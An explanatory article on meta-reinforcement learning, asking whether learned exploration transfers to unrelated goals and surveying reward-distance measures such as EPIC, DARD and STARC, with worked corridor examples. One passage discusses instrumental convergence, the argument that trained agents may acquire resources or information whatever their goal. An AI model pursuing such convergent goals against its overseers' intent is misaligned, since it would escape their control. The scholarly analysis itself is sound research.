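# How unrelated are the test rewards? Measuring distance between reward functions in studies of exploration transfer

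## What it means to say that exploration transfers to new goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number that scores each of its steps. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), the agent practises on many problems so that it can adapt to a new one within a few attempts. To adapt quickly, it must find out what the new problem is, so agents trained this way often learn to explore. Researchers have tested such agents on goals not used in training, and some report that the exploration carries over. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the new goals differ from the training goals, which can be measured in more than one way.

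### A corridor with two ends

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle cell of a five-cell corridor. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are to move one cell left or right. A *transition* is a single step from state s, by action a, to the next state s′. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions and the rules that determine which state follows which. An *episode* is one run, which here ends when the agent reaches either end of the corridor. The next episode starts from the middle again.

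A designer encodes a goal as a *reward function* R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to every transition. Suppose the corridor has two possible reward functions. Under both, stepping into the left end gives a reward of 1. Stepping into the right end gives a reward of 3 under one and 0 under the other, and all other steps give 0. A *task* is an environment together with a reward function, so this corridor makes two tasks. The agent gets the task with the reward of 3 one time in four, and it cannot tell beforehand which task it is in.

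The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones weighted less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the left end gives a reward of 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, for a return of 0.9. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the situation may include what the agent remembers of earlier episodes.

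To *exploit* is to take whatever looks best on present information. In a single episode that means going left, because the right end offers an average return of only 0.675 (a quarter of 2.7). To *explore* is to act so as to gain information about the task, at some cost in immediate reward. Exploring begins to pay once the agent can try the same task again, since one visit to the right end settles what to do in every later episode. The expected total returns are:

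| Episodes in the same task | Always go left | Try the right end first, then use the better end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.025 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.725 |

According to *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), an agent that has no opportunity to retry has no need to explore, and its rational choice is the action it currently expects to yield the most reward. The top row is an instance of this.

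### How meta-RL produces an explorer

Meta-RL turns this arithmetic into a training signal. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The training program starts by drawing a task from the *training family*, the set or distribution of reward functions that the designer has prepared (the environments may vary too). The agent acts in that one task for several episodes, a stretch that Beck and colleagues call a trial, and uses what it has observed in earlier episodes to adapt in later ones. That is the inner loop. In the outer loop, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters θ so as to raise the total return over a trial, and the program draws new tasks. The quantity that training tries to raise is

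J(θ) = E[ Σ G(τᵢ) ], with i running from K to the end of the trial,

where τᵢ is the i-th episode, counting from zero, and the average E runs over tasks drawn from the family. K is the number of free episodes that the agent gets before returns start to count. In the corridor, with K = 0, a fruitless visit to the right end costs 0.9. With K = 1 it costs nothing, so training favours bolder exploration.

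A well-known design, RL², gives the agent a recurrent neural network whose internal memory persists through the whole trial. At each step the network receives the current state, the last action and the last reward. It needs the reward because only the 3 or the 0 at the right end shows which corridor the agent is in. The network learns to explore without being instructed to. Over four-episode trials, an agent that tries the right end first earns 4.725 on average and one that always goes left earns 3.6, so the outer loop moves the parameters toward trying the right end first.

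Another design, MAML, learns starting parameters from which an agent can learn a new task with a little ordinary training. Beck and colleagues point out that MAML can, under specific conditions, learn tasks from outside its training family because its inner loop keeps a general-purpose learning rule, whereas an RL² agent trained on a narrow family may generalise poorly beyond it.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing the agent after training. Researchers freeze what the agent learned across tasks, and only its task-specific part adapts, over a limited number of attempts at each unseen task. Any exploration at this stage comes either from training or from something the designers put in by hand.

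### New draws, withheld regions and new objectives

A *held-out task* is one that researchers use only for testing, but some of these tests are much more demanding than others. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to walk to an unknown goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A test on *new draws* picks new points on the same circle. The agent may never have trained on those exact goals, but it has trained on goals on both sides of them. Success shows that the agent did more than memorise a list of locations, and standard meta-RL aims for this kind of adaptation.

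A harder test excludes part of the goal family from training. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a hidden goal on a plane while a wind pushed them in an unknown direction. Training covered every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quadrant. They then tested the agents on new goals in the three familiar quadrants and on goals in the *withheld region*. Beck and colleagues note that generalisation gets harder when the training and test distributions share no support, meaning that no task can come from both. This is true of the withheld quadrant, even though the task there is still to reach a location.

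In a test on *new objectives*, the reward is for a different task altogether. Grigsby and colleagues also trained a simulated walking body in 10,000 random variations of its build and surroundings, always with the same reward for walking. They then tested it on standing and running, which they class as closely related to walking, and on walking backward, crouching and crouch-walking, which require behaviour that the training reward never encouraged. This grouping is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which behaviours are similar. Someone who looked only at direction of travel might consider walking backward less similar to walking than crouching is.

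### The argument from transfer to a general tendency

Exploration under new goals would be a modest engineering result if it did not seem to support a larger conclusion. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent explores when it acts under the test rewards.
2. The test rewards are unrelated to the training rewards.
3. Training produced the exploration; the designers did not build it in.
4. So the agent has a tendency to seek information whatever its goal.

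The claim that exploration transfers depends mostly on premise 2. If the test goals resemble the training goals, the agent may only be repeating a search routine that happened to suit the goals it practised on, and how it would behave under other goals is still unknown.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give the general form of this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper on the risks of advanced AI. Their working rule is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so they argue that training on many tasks could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. This goal would then tend to be useful after training for roughly the same reasons that it earned reward during training. The argument above applies the same reasoning to information,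 since an agent that does not know its task nearly always gains by finding out what it is.

The conclusion bears on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Gathering information is a natural candidate, as is acquiring resources. How far the thesis holds is disputed. Ngo and colleagues cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues showing that, in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward states whose average value across many reward functions is high. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It finds no reason to give better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires will choose to enhance its own cognition or acquire resources, although it finds some weaker biases in what such an agent would choose.

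Both sides of that dispute reason about ideally rational agents with goals picked from a vast space. A transfer study adds a different kind of evidence because it tests a trained agent on a small sample of goals from that space. If the sampled goals are close to the training goals, the results provide little evidence about most goals.

### Learned exploration and what it amounts to

Premise 3, that the exploration came from training, can be tested directly. Designers can build exploration into an agent by, for example, having it take a random action now and then (ε-greedy), giving extra credit to options it has seldom tried (upper confidence bounds), or adding a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) left all of these out of the agent's objective and trained it for reward alone. One of their tests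 was a three-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses among three options that each give a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge, the agent scored 0.70 when the same bandit lasted 30 episodes on average, and 0.04, no better than chance, when it lasted one episode on average. Cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced its score to chance. Exploration can therefore arise from reward alone when tasks recur and the agent can remember them, as the corridor arithmetic would predict.

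Another result from Rentschler and Roberts fits the arithmetic less well. When they removed all credit for later episodes, so that gathering information for the future brought no reward, the bandit agent kept exploring with no appreciable loss. They attribute this to the agent varying its choices while it has little evidence and settling down as evidence builds up, much as in Thompson sampling, which picks options at random in proportion to how likely each is to be the best. In a gridworld, where an agent must find its way across a map, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so credit for later episodes did help there. Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions with the aim of acquiring information, but they measure it mainly by total reward, and the bandit result suggests that an agent can earn that reward without having any such aim.

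This makes the step to the conclusion less secure than it looks, even if all three premises hold. A tendency to seek information "whatever its goal" might mean that the agent explores whenever information would serve its current goal, or that it explores out of habit, whether or not the information is useful. Ngo and colleagues make a similar distinction between instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and terminal goals, which it pursues for their own sake. A corridor that lasts one episode would separate the two kinds of agent, because going to the right end lowers expected return by 0.225 and can teach the agent nothing that it will ever use. Most transfer tests offer several episodes, in which both kinds would explore. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly cautions that a language model's high score on a benchmark of convergent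 behaviours does not establish that the model has a matching internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

A single study can also support one premise but not another. Grigsby and colleagues used some of the more distant test objectives in the field, but they trained their agent partly with a curiosity reward for reaching new states within a trial. Because this reward partly builds in the agent's exploration, the study cannot support premise 3, however distant the test objectives are.

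### The trouble with "unrelated"

Further experiments cannot settle Premise 2, because "unrelated" has no agreed meaning. If the designers withhold the upper-left quarter of the circle of goals, from 90 to 180 degrees, a test goal at 91 degrees lies outside the training family. But it is only about 0.035 of a radius from a training goal at 89 degrees, so an agent that walked to the training goal would almost reach the test goal. Meanwhile, the goals at 30 and 210 degrees both belong to the training family, yet they lie on opposite sides of the circle, so walking toward one means walking away from the other. The goal at 91 degrees is therefore unrelated to the training goals if "unrelated" means outside the training family, but not if it means requiring different behavior.

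Comparing the probability distributions of tasks gives a different result again. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves a limit on how much return an agent can lose between training tasks and test tasks from another distribution. Part of that limit is a divergence between the two distributions, which Liu splits into separate terms for starting states, dynamics and rewards. The divergence measures mismatch precisely when the distributions overlap, but it becomes infinite as soon as training includes tasks that the test distribution cannot produce. On the circle, it is infinite both for a test at 91 degrees and for a test that rewards the agent for standing still, so it cannot show which is further from training.

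Other researchers compare the reward functions themselves, using distances such as EPIC and STARC that first remove differences which do not affect what an agent should prefer. Zero correlation on such a measure is a natural definition of "unrelated", but the word could also mean that a goal was absent from training or that it requires different behaviour. The same goal can meet one of these definitions and fail another, so a researcher who calls a test goal unrelated has to specify which one they mean.

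## When two reward functions express the same goal

Two reward functions can express the same goal in different numbers, and any measure of the distance between goals has to account for this. In a finite environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The *L2 distance* between two such lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It is the obvious way to compare them, but it gives misleading results even in the five-cell corridor.

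Suppose R is the reward function of the corridor task in which the left end gives 1 and the right end gives 3. Under 100R, an agent that walks right earns 270 instead of 2.7, and one that walks left earns 90 instead of 0.9. The ranking of policies stays the same, yet the L2 distance between R and 100R is about 313 (counting only steps that can happen). The L2 distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.06, but they rank policies in opposite orders, so walking right beats walking left under the first and loses to it under the second. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this holds in general. For positive c and ε, R and cR can be arbitrarily far apart while ranking all policies the same way, and εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close while ranking them in opposite orders.

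### Why the whole ranking matters

Two reward functions are *equivalent* in an environment if they rank all policies π in the same order by expected return, J(π). A looser standard would require only that they have the same best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how reward functions that meet this looser standard can still lead to bad outcomes. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, while the agent's reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wishes, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

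The looser standard also fails for exploration. Suppose the reward at the left end of the corridor rises from 1 to 2 in both tasks. The best policy is still to go right if the right end gives 3 and left if it gives 0. But an agent that does not know its task now earns 7.2 over four episodes by always going left, and only 6.75 by trying the right end first. Trying the right end first was the better plan when the left end gave 1, so the change has removed the reason to explore.

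### Three changes that preserve the ranking

The simplest is *positive scaling*. Multiplying every reward by a constant c > 0 multiplies every J(π) by c, so the order cannot change.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an episode, the added terms come to

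[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later brackets cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, the first term shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

If the cell just before the right end of the corridor has a potential of 2 and every other cell has a potential of 0, the first step to the right gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 0, and the step into the right end gives 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3. The return is still 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7. An agent that takes the first step and then turns back gets 1.8 followed by −2, which discounts to −1.8, so it gains nothing. In slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues describe shaping as moving reward in time.

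If episodes end, the potential must be zero wherever they end. Otherwise, the last potential term does not cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds this condition into its definition. The condition matters even for a constant bonus. Adding c to every reward is a form of shaping in an environment that runs forever, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) everywhere, but not in the corridor, where episodes can end. With a bonus of 1 per step, an agent that paces the corridor forever collects 10, while one that walks to the right end collects only 4.6.

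Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential-based shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often want to add hints to a reward, such as credit for getting closer to a target, but some well-known hints had taught agents unwanted behaviour. Ng and colleagues traced this behaviour to bonuses that did not come from a potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding anything other than potential-based shaping to a reward can change which policies are best.

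With such an assumption, a third change is possible. *S′-redistribution* alters the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same, for every state and action. Suppose that the step into the right end succeeds three times in four and that otherwise the agent slips back to the middle. A reward of 3 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 2.25, and so does a reward of 2 for arriving and 3 for slipping, even though the second gives more for slipping. Because the agent chooses the action and not the outcome, both rewards favor the same actions. Rewards for impossible steps, such as a leap from one end of the corridor to the other, can take any value.

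### No other change does

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list is complete. In a finite environment where the agent can reach every state, and with a fixed discount, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, in any order, can turn the first into the second.

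Utility theory helps explain why there are three changes rather than two. Two utility functions express the same preferences over all lotteries exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. In reinforcement learning, the return of a path through the environment serves as its utility. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), scaling and shaping the reward correspond exactly to multiplying the return by a positive number and adding a constant. But a policy cannot produce every lottery over paths, and this allows the third change, redistribution. In the slippery corridor, no policy can arrive at the right end without risking a slip, so reward can be moved between arriving and slipping without changing how policies compare, as long as the expected reward of each action stays the same.

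This extra freedom to change the reward applies only within a single environment. If the floor becomes more slippery and the step succeeds only half the time, the reward of 3 for arriving averages 1.5, while the reward that was equivalent to it averages 2.5. Gleave and colleagues therefore use a narrower definition of equivalence that allows only scaling and shaping, which guarantees the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics. The right definition for a transfer study depends on its design. If the test tasks keep the training environment and change only the reward, all three changes preserve the goal. If the environment changes too, rewards that were equivalent during training may not be equivalent in the test.

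### Reducing a reward to a standard form

The fractions 2/4 and 50/100 look different, but both reduce to 1/2. *Canonicalisation* does the same for reward functions:

1. Replace R with c(R), a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from R by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide c(R) by its size, for instance by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that R and 100R give the same result.
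3. Compare the results for the two rewards. If they are identical, the goals are the same.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues require the function c to be linear, to change R only by shaping and redistribution, and to give two rewards the same representative exactly when they differ by those changes alone. If c(R) is zero everywhere, step 2 is skipped because it would divide by zero. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call such rewards *trivial*, since every policy earns the same under them. A trivial reward can still have nonzero values. For example, shaping a reward of zero with the corridor potential gives 1.8 for one step and −2 for two others, but the result still expresses no goal.

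EPIC, the method of Gleave and colleagues, removes shaping with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from some fixed distribution, A is an action drawn from another, and E is the average over the draws. To check that a potential disappears, replace R with its shaped version and write m for the average of Φ over the state distribution. Each term then picks up something extra:

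| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −E[γR(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so R and its shaped version have the same canonical form. In that form, the average reward for leaving any state is zero.

The formula does not use the environment's dynamics. It draws the next state S′ regardless of whether the agent could reach it. As a result, rewards for impossible steps affect the canonical form, and the formula does not remove redistribution. Gleave and colleagues chose this design because a step that is impossible in training may become possible later. It is a drawback when comparing rewards within one known environment, because two rewards that agree on every step the agent can take may still get different canonical forms.

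Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give a version that does use the dynamics, called *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL). One picks any policy π and uses the same one for every reward. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the state that actually follows from taking action a in s. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping disappears because it lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), which offsets what it adds to the reward. The formula also has a familiar meaning. The expected value of R + γV(S′) is the return from taking action a once and following π afterwards, so subtracting V(s) leaves the amount by which a beats the policy's own average. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the *advantage* of the action under π.

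In the corridor, π chooses between the two moves with equal probability at every cell. The table gives the original reward R, the shaped version from above, and their canonical form, which is the same for both.

| Step | R | Shaped R | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle to the cell on its right | 0 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Middle to the cell on its left | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Right-hand cell to the right end | 3 | 1 | 0.82 |
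| Right-hand cell back to the middle | 0 | −2 | −0.82 |
| Left-hand cell to the left end | 1 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Left-hand cell back to the middle | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

VAL gives the step into the left end a negative value, even though that step earns a reward of 1, because turning back would keep the right end within reach. VAL scores each step by how it changes the agent's prospects, which the raw rewards may not show.

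The *minimal-norm* version picks the reward with the lowest sum of squared entries from all those that differ from R by shaping and redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one. Skalse and Abate use this version in their 2024 paper. It is convenient for proofs but harder to compute than VAL. A summary of *STARC* on the Alignment Forum notes that researchers can estimate VAL even in large environments. They need only a fixed policy, an estimate of its values and some sampled steps.

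### The geometry of preferences

Canonicalisation throws away most of the numbers in a reward function. To see why so few of them matter, it helps to separate what the agent does from what it earns. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy makes each transition, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ × (probability that step t goes from s by action a to s′).

The expected return is then the sum, over all transitions, of occupancy times reward, or J(π) = η · R. For an agent that walks right in the corridor, the first step has occupancy 1 and the second 0.9, so J = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The occupancies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis per transition, and a reward function defines a direction in that space, with policies ranked by how far they lie in that direction.

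The points fill only part of the space. The dynamics fix how each action's occupancy divides among the possible next states, so with |S| states and |A| actions, at most |S||A| occupancies can vary freely, one for each state-action pair. An agent can also leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there, which adds one equation per state and reduces the number of free dimensions to |S|(|A| − 1). Any part of a reward perpendicular to this smaller space adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot affect how the policies rank. Shaping and redistribution change only that part.

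Skalse and Abate use the same count to prove that no further changes exist. They show that the policies fill a solid region of the |S|(|A| − 1)-dimensional space. Two directions can put all the points in a solid region in the same order only if they are the same direction, so the only thing left to change is the length of the arrow, which is positive scaling.

The corridor table illustrates this count. The agent chooses between two actions in each of three cells, so 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 numbers should determine its preferences. The six entries in the VAL column form pairs of equal size and opposite sign, because the advantages under a coin-tossing policy must average zero in every cell. The three numbers are therefore 0.45, 0.82 and 0.18. Only their ratios matter, because scale does not affect the agent's preferences.

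### A new-looking reward can be an old one

Gleave and colleagues illustrate equivalence with a 3×3 grid in which an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. With nine states and five actions, a reward function has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 dimensions, but only 36 affect preferences. Two of their rewards, Sparse and Dense, look quite different as heatmaps, but Dense is Sparse after shaping and rescaling, so the EPIC distance between them is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

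Watching trained agents can also make two different goals look the same. Path and Cliff, two more rewards on the same grid, have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. Their optimal policies differ when the floor is slippery. The best policy for Cliff then detours along the top row, incurring a penalty of −1, to avoid the risk of slipping into a cell with a penalty of −4.

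A second example from Gleave and colleagues is closer to the tasks in transfer studies. An agent speeds up or slows down along a line and has to reach the origin. The sparse reward gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin. The dense reward adds a shaping term whose potential is the distance from the origin. This term gives the agent a bonus for moving away from the origin, but the agent loses the bonus later, either on the return journey or through small deductions for as long as it stays away. The estimated EPIC distance between the two rewards is below 0.001.

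A third reward, which seems the most natural dense version of the goal, is minus the agent's distance from the origin at each step. It is not a rewriting of the sparse reward, because its terms do not cancel along the path. An agent that takes longer to arrive therefore accumulates a larger total penalty. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that this reward lies 0.55 to 0.63 from the other rewards in the experiment.

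The look of a reward function is therefore poor evidence for premise 2 of the argument from transfer, that the test rewards are unrelated to the training rewards. Suppose researchers train an agent with a reward for reaching a hidden target, test it with a reward for progress toward the same targets, and report that exploration carried over to a new objective. If the progress reward comes from a potential, the test has no new objective. The same is true if the test reward is only in different units, or differs only on steps the agent can never take. Researchers can check for this by canonicalising both rewards before comparing them, which takes little work because they wrote the reward functions themselves.

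Such a test may still be hard for the agent. An RL² network, for example, takes the last reward as an input and may never have received a reward of −2 before. Rewriting the reward can also make a task easier. If the designers shape the corridor's reward only in the task where the right end gives 3, the first step to the right gives 1.8 in that task and 0 in the other, so the agent can identify the task before it reaches the end. Equivalent reward functions rank courses of action the same way, but they can differ in how quickly they reveal the task to the agent.

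## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Canonicalisation shows whether two reward functions express the same goal, but not how far apart they are if they don't. Researchers have proposed four main distances to measure this: EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD. All four put each reward function into a standard form and compare those forms. They differ in which transitions they use and what they guarantee, and they can give very different results for the same two goals.

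Researchers designed these distances to check learned rewards, not to grade transfer tests. When a goal is too complicated to write down, engineers often train a model to predict the reward from human judgements or demonstrations, and then need to know how close the model is to the intended reward. They usually check this by training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does. This is slow, and if the agent does badly, the problem may be the reward or the agent's training. Recent alternatives to these distances have the same purpose. The trajectory alignment coefficient compares how a person and a reward function rank the same behaviour, and other work compares reward models by maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of the gap between two probability distributions.

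For this purpose, a distance should track *regret*, which is the return lost under one reward by following a policy chosen for another. The two corridor rewards are R₃ and R₀, named after what each gives at the right end. The best policy for R₀ is to walk left. Under R₃, that policy earns 0.9 and the best policy earns 2.7, so the regret is 1.8.

### EPIC and the choice of coverage

EPIC needs two reward functions and a *coverage distribution*, which sets how likely each transition is to enter the comparison. One draws transitions from this distribution, works out the canonical value of each under both rewards, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two lists. The *Pearson distance* is then

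D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated. The Path and Cliff rewards from the 3×3 grid are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

For the corridor rewards, ρ is 0.27 and the EPIC distance is 0.61 when all 50 combinations of state, action and next state are equally likely. If the comparison covers only the six steps the agent can take, the distance is 0.65.

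Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees low regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for R_A and R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ D(R_A, R_B),

where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the numbers in R_A. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the steps that these two policies take. For every transition and at every moment, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under either policy. An agent that walks right in the corridor is certain to enter the right end on its second move. Under uniform coverage, that step has a probability of 1/50, so K must be 50. If the coverage distribution leaves out a step that one of the policies takes, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

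The bound applies to environments that nobody has tested, provided the coverage includes what the best policies would do there, but it is very loose. In the corridor, the factor in front of D is in the thousands, while no policy can lose more than 2.7 under R₃, so the bound rules nothing out until the distance falls below about 0.001. Leaving impossible steps out of the coverage reduces K from 50 to 6, but the bound is still uninformative at a distance of, say, 0.1.

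Only experiments can show whether distances of that size predict anything. Gleave and colleagues ran one in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models: one by regression on the true reward, one from preferences between short stretches of behaviour, and two from expert demonstrations. They measured each model's distance from the true reward in the original maze, using a mixture of random and expert behaviour as coverage. Then they trained new agents on each model, in that maze and in a second one where the wall had moved so far that policies from the first maze ran into it.

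| Reward used to train the agent | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Demonstrations (states only) | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separates the good models from the bad ones, even in a maze that was not used to measure it, but it does not rank the good ones. In the new maze, the agents trained on the preference model did best of the three and those trained on the true reward did worst. The return also does not fall steadily with distance, since a model at 0.40 did almost as badly as one at 0.89.

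Computing the distance is also much faster than training agents. For 25 comparisons in a simpler task, a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds, whereas training the agents would have taken more than four hours.

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage did badly in both mazes, with returns of about −30. But its distance from the true reward is only 0.02 when the coverage comes from random behaviour, and less than 0.0001 when it comes from expert behaviour, because neither often reaches that spot. The distance rises to 0.40 under the mixture, which gets around the wall more often and strays from the direct path.

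The same thing could happen in a transfer study if researchers take their coverage from what the agent did in training. A test reward that differs from the training reward only in places the agent never visited would then look identical to it, even though an agent exploring under the test reward may well reach those places. It is safer to cover every step that is plausible in the test environment, whether or not the trained agent has taken it.

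Apart from Mirage, EPIC was fairly stable. The learned models' distances changed by less than a factor of two across the three kinds of coverage, and their order stayed the same. A simpler measure, the correlation between two rewards' totals over whole episodes, was less reliable. In a task with varying starting points, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. But in Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, it detected a similarity that EPIC missed. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, the value for zero correlation, between rewards for running and for backflipping, whether or not they favoured the same direction. The simpler measure gave a smaller distance when they did. Two rewards can therefore be uncorrelated from step to step and still tend to be high in the same episodes.

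### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC's canonical form uses rewards for impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This causes trouble with learned rewards, because a model not trained on such steps can assign them almost any value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed DARD to deal with this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Unlike EPIC, DARD needs a model of the environment's dynamics. It uses this model to generate the next states for canonicalising, so they are states the agent could reach from where it is, or at least nearby ones. It then computes the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

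One test of DARD used Bouncing Balls, an environment in which an agent crosses an area full of moving obstacles. One reward in the test equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones, so it gives an agent in that environment the same goal as the true reward. DARD put the distance between the two at 0, and EPIC put it at 0.64. EPIC's error was about as large for a reward model learned by regression, which it put 0.69 from the true reward, compared with 0.03 for DARD. Agents trained on that model did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward.

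In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC even ranked two learned reward models in the wrong order. It put the model learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than the model learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but agents trained on the preference model earned a return of 33, while those trained on the regression model earned 82. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression model. This gap is small for such a large difference in return, so the order of DARD distances seems more trustworthy than their size.

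Wulfe and colleagues also found a weakness in DARD, which compares each step with its neighbours. If they all earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and is rewarded for being close to a target, the differences between them are mostly noise.

Skalse and colleagues have deeper objections. DARD's transformation removes shaping, but the reward it produces may not express the original goal, because the formula subtracts a term that depends on the current and next state together in a way that no shaping term can. Applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once. So it is unclear whether two rewards at DARD distance 0 always express the same goal, and nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

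DARD also doesn't fully exclude impossible steps, because that same term can include them. In a counterexample from Skalse and colleagues, an environment has three states in a ring, and every action leads to the next state. Two rewards give 0 for every possible step and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy earns 0 under both, so both rewards rank all policies equally, yet the DARD distance between them is above 0.

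### STARC and its guarantees

STARC is a family of distances. Each one puts the two rewards into a canonical form that removes shaping and redistribution, divides each result by its size, and measures the distance between them. The user chooses the canonical form and the measures of size and distance. With VAL as the canonical form and the ordinary L2 norm for both measures, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and halving it puts it on EPIC's scale.

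The corridor shows how much the choice of method can matter. VAL gives these values, with the opposite move in each cell having the same value with its sign reversed:

| Move | R₃ | R₀ |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle to the right | 0.45 | −0.23 |
| From the right-hand cell into the right end | 0.82 | −0.17 |
| From the left-hand cell into the left end | −0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlation between the columns across all six moves is −0.73, so the STARC distance is 1.86. That is 0.93 on EPIC's scale, where EPIC itself gave 0.61. EPIC mostly compares the reward for each step, and both functions give 1 at the left end. VAL compares how each move changes the agent's expected return, and in all three cells the move that helps under one reward hurts under the other. These are the only two rewards in the corridor agent's training family. A researcher could call them loosely related based on EPIC, or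 nearly opposite based on STARC.

Skalse and colleagues argue for STARC on the basis of two properties. A distance d is *sound* if a small distance guarantees low regret. Precisely, there must be a constant U such that, for any two policies where R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the return an agent loses under R₁ by switching from π₁ to π₂, where the switch does not lower its return under R₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, so the loss is measured as a fraction of that range.

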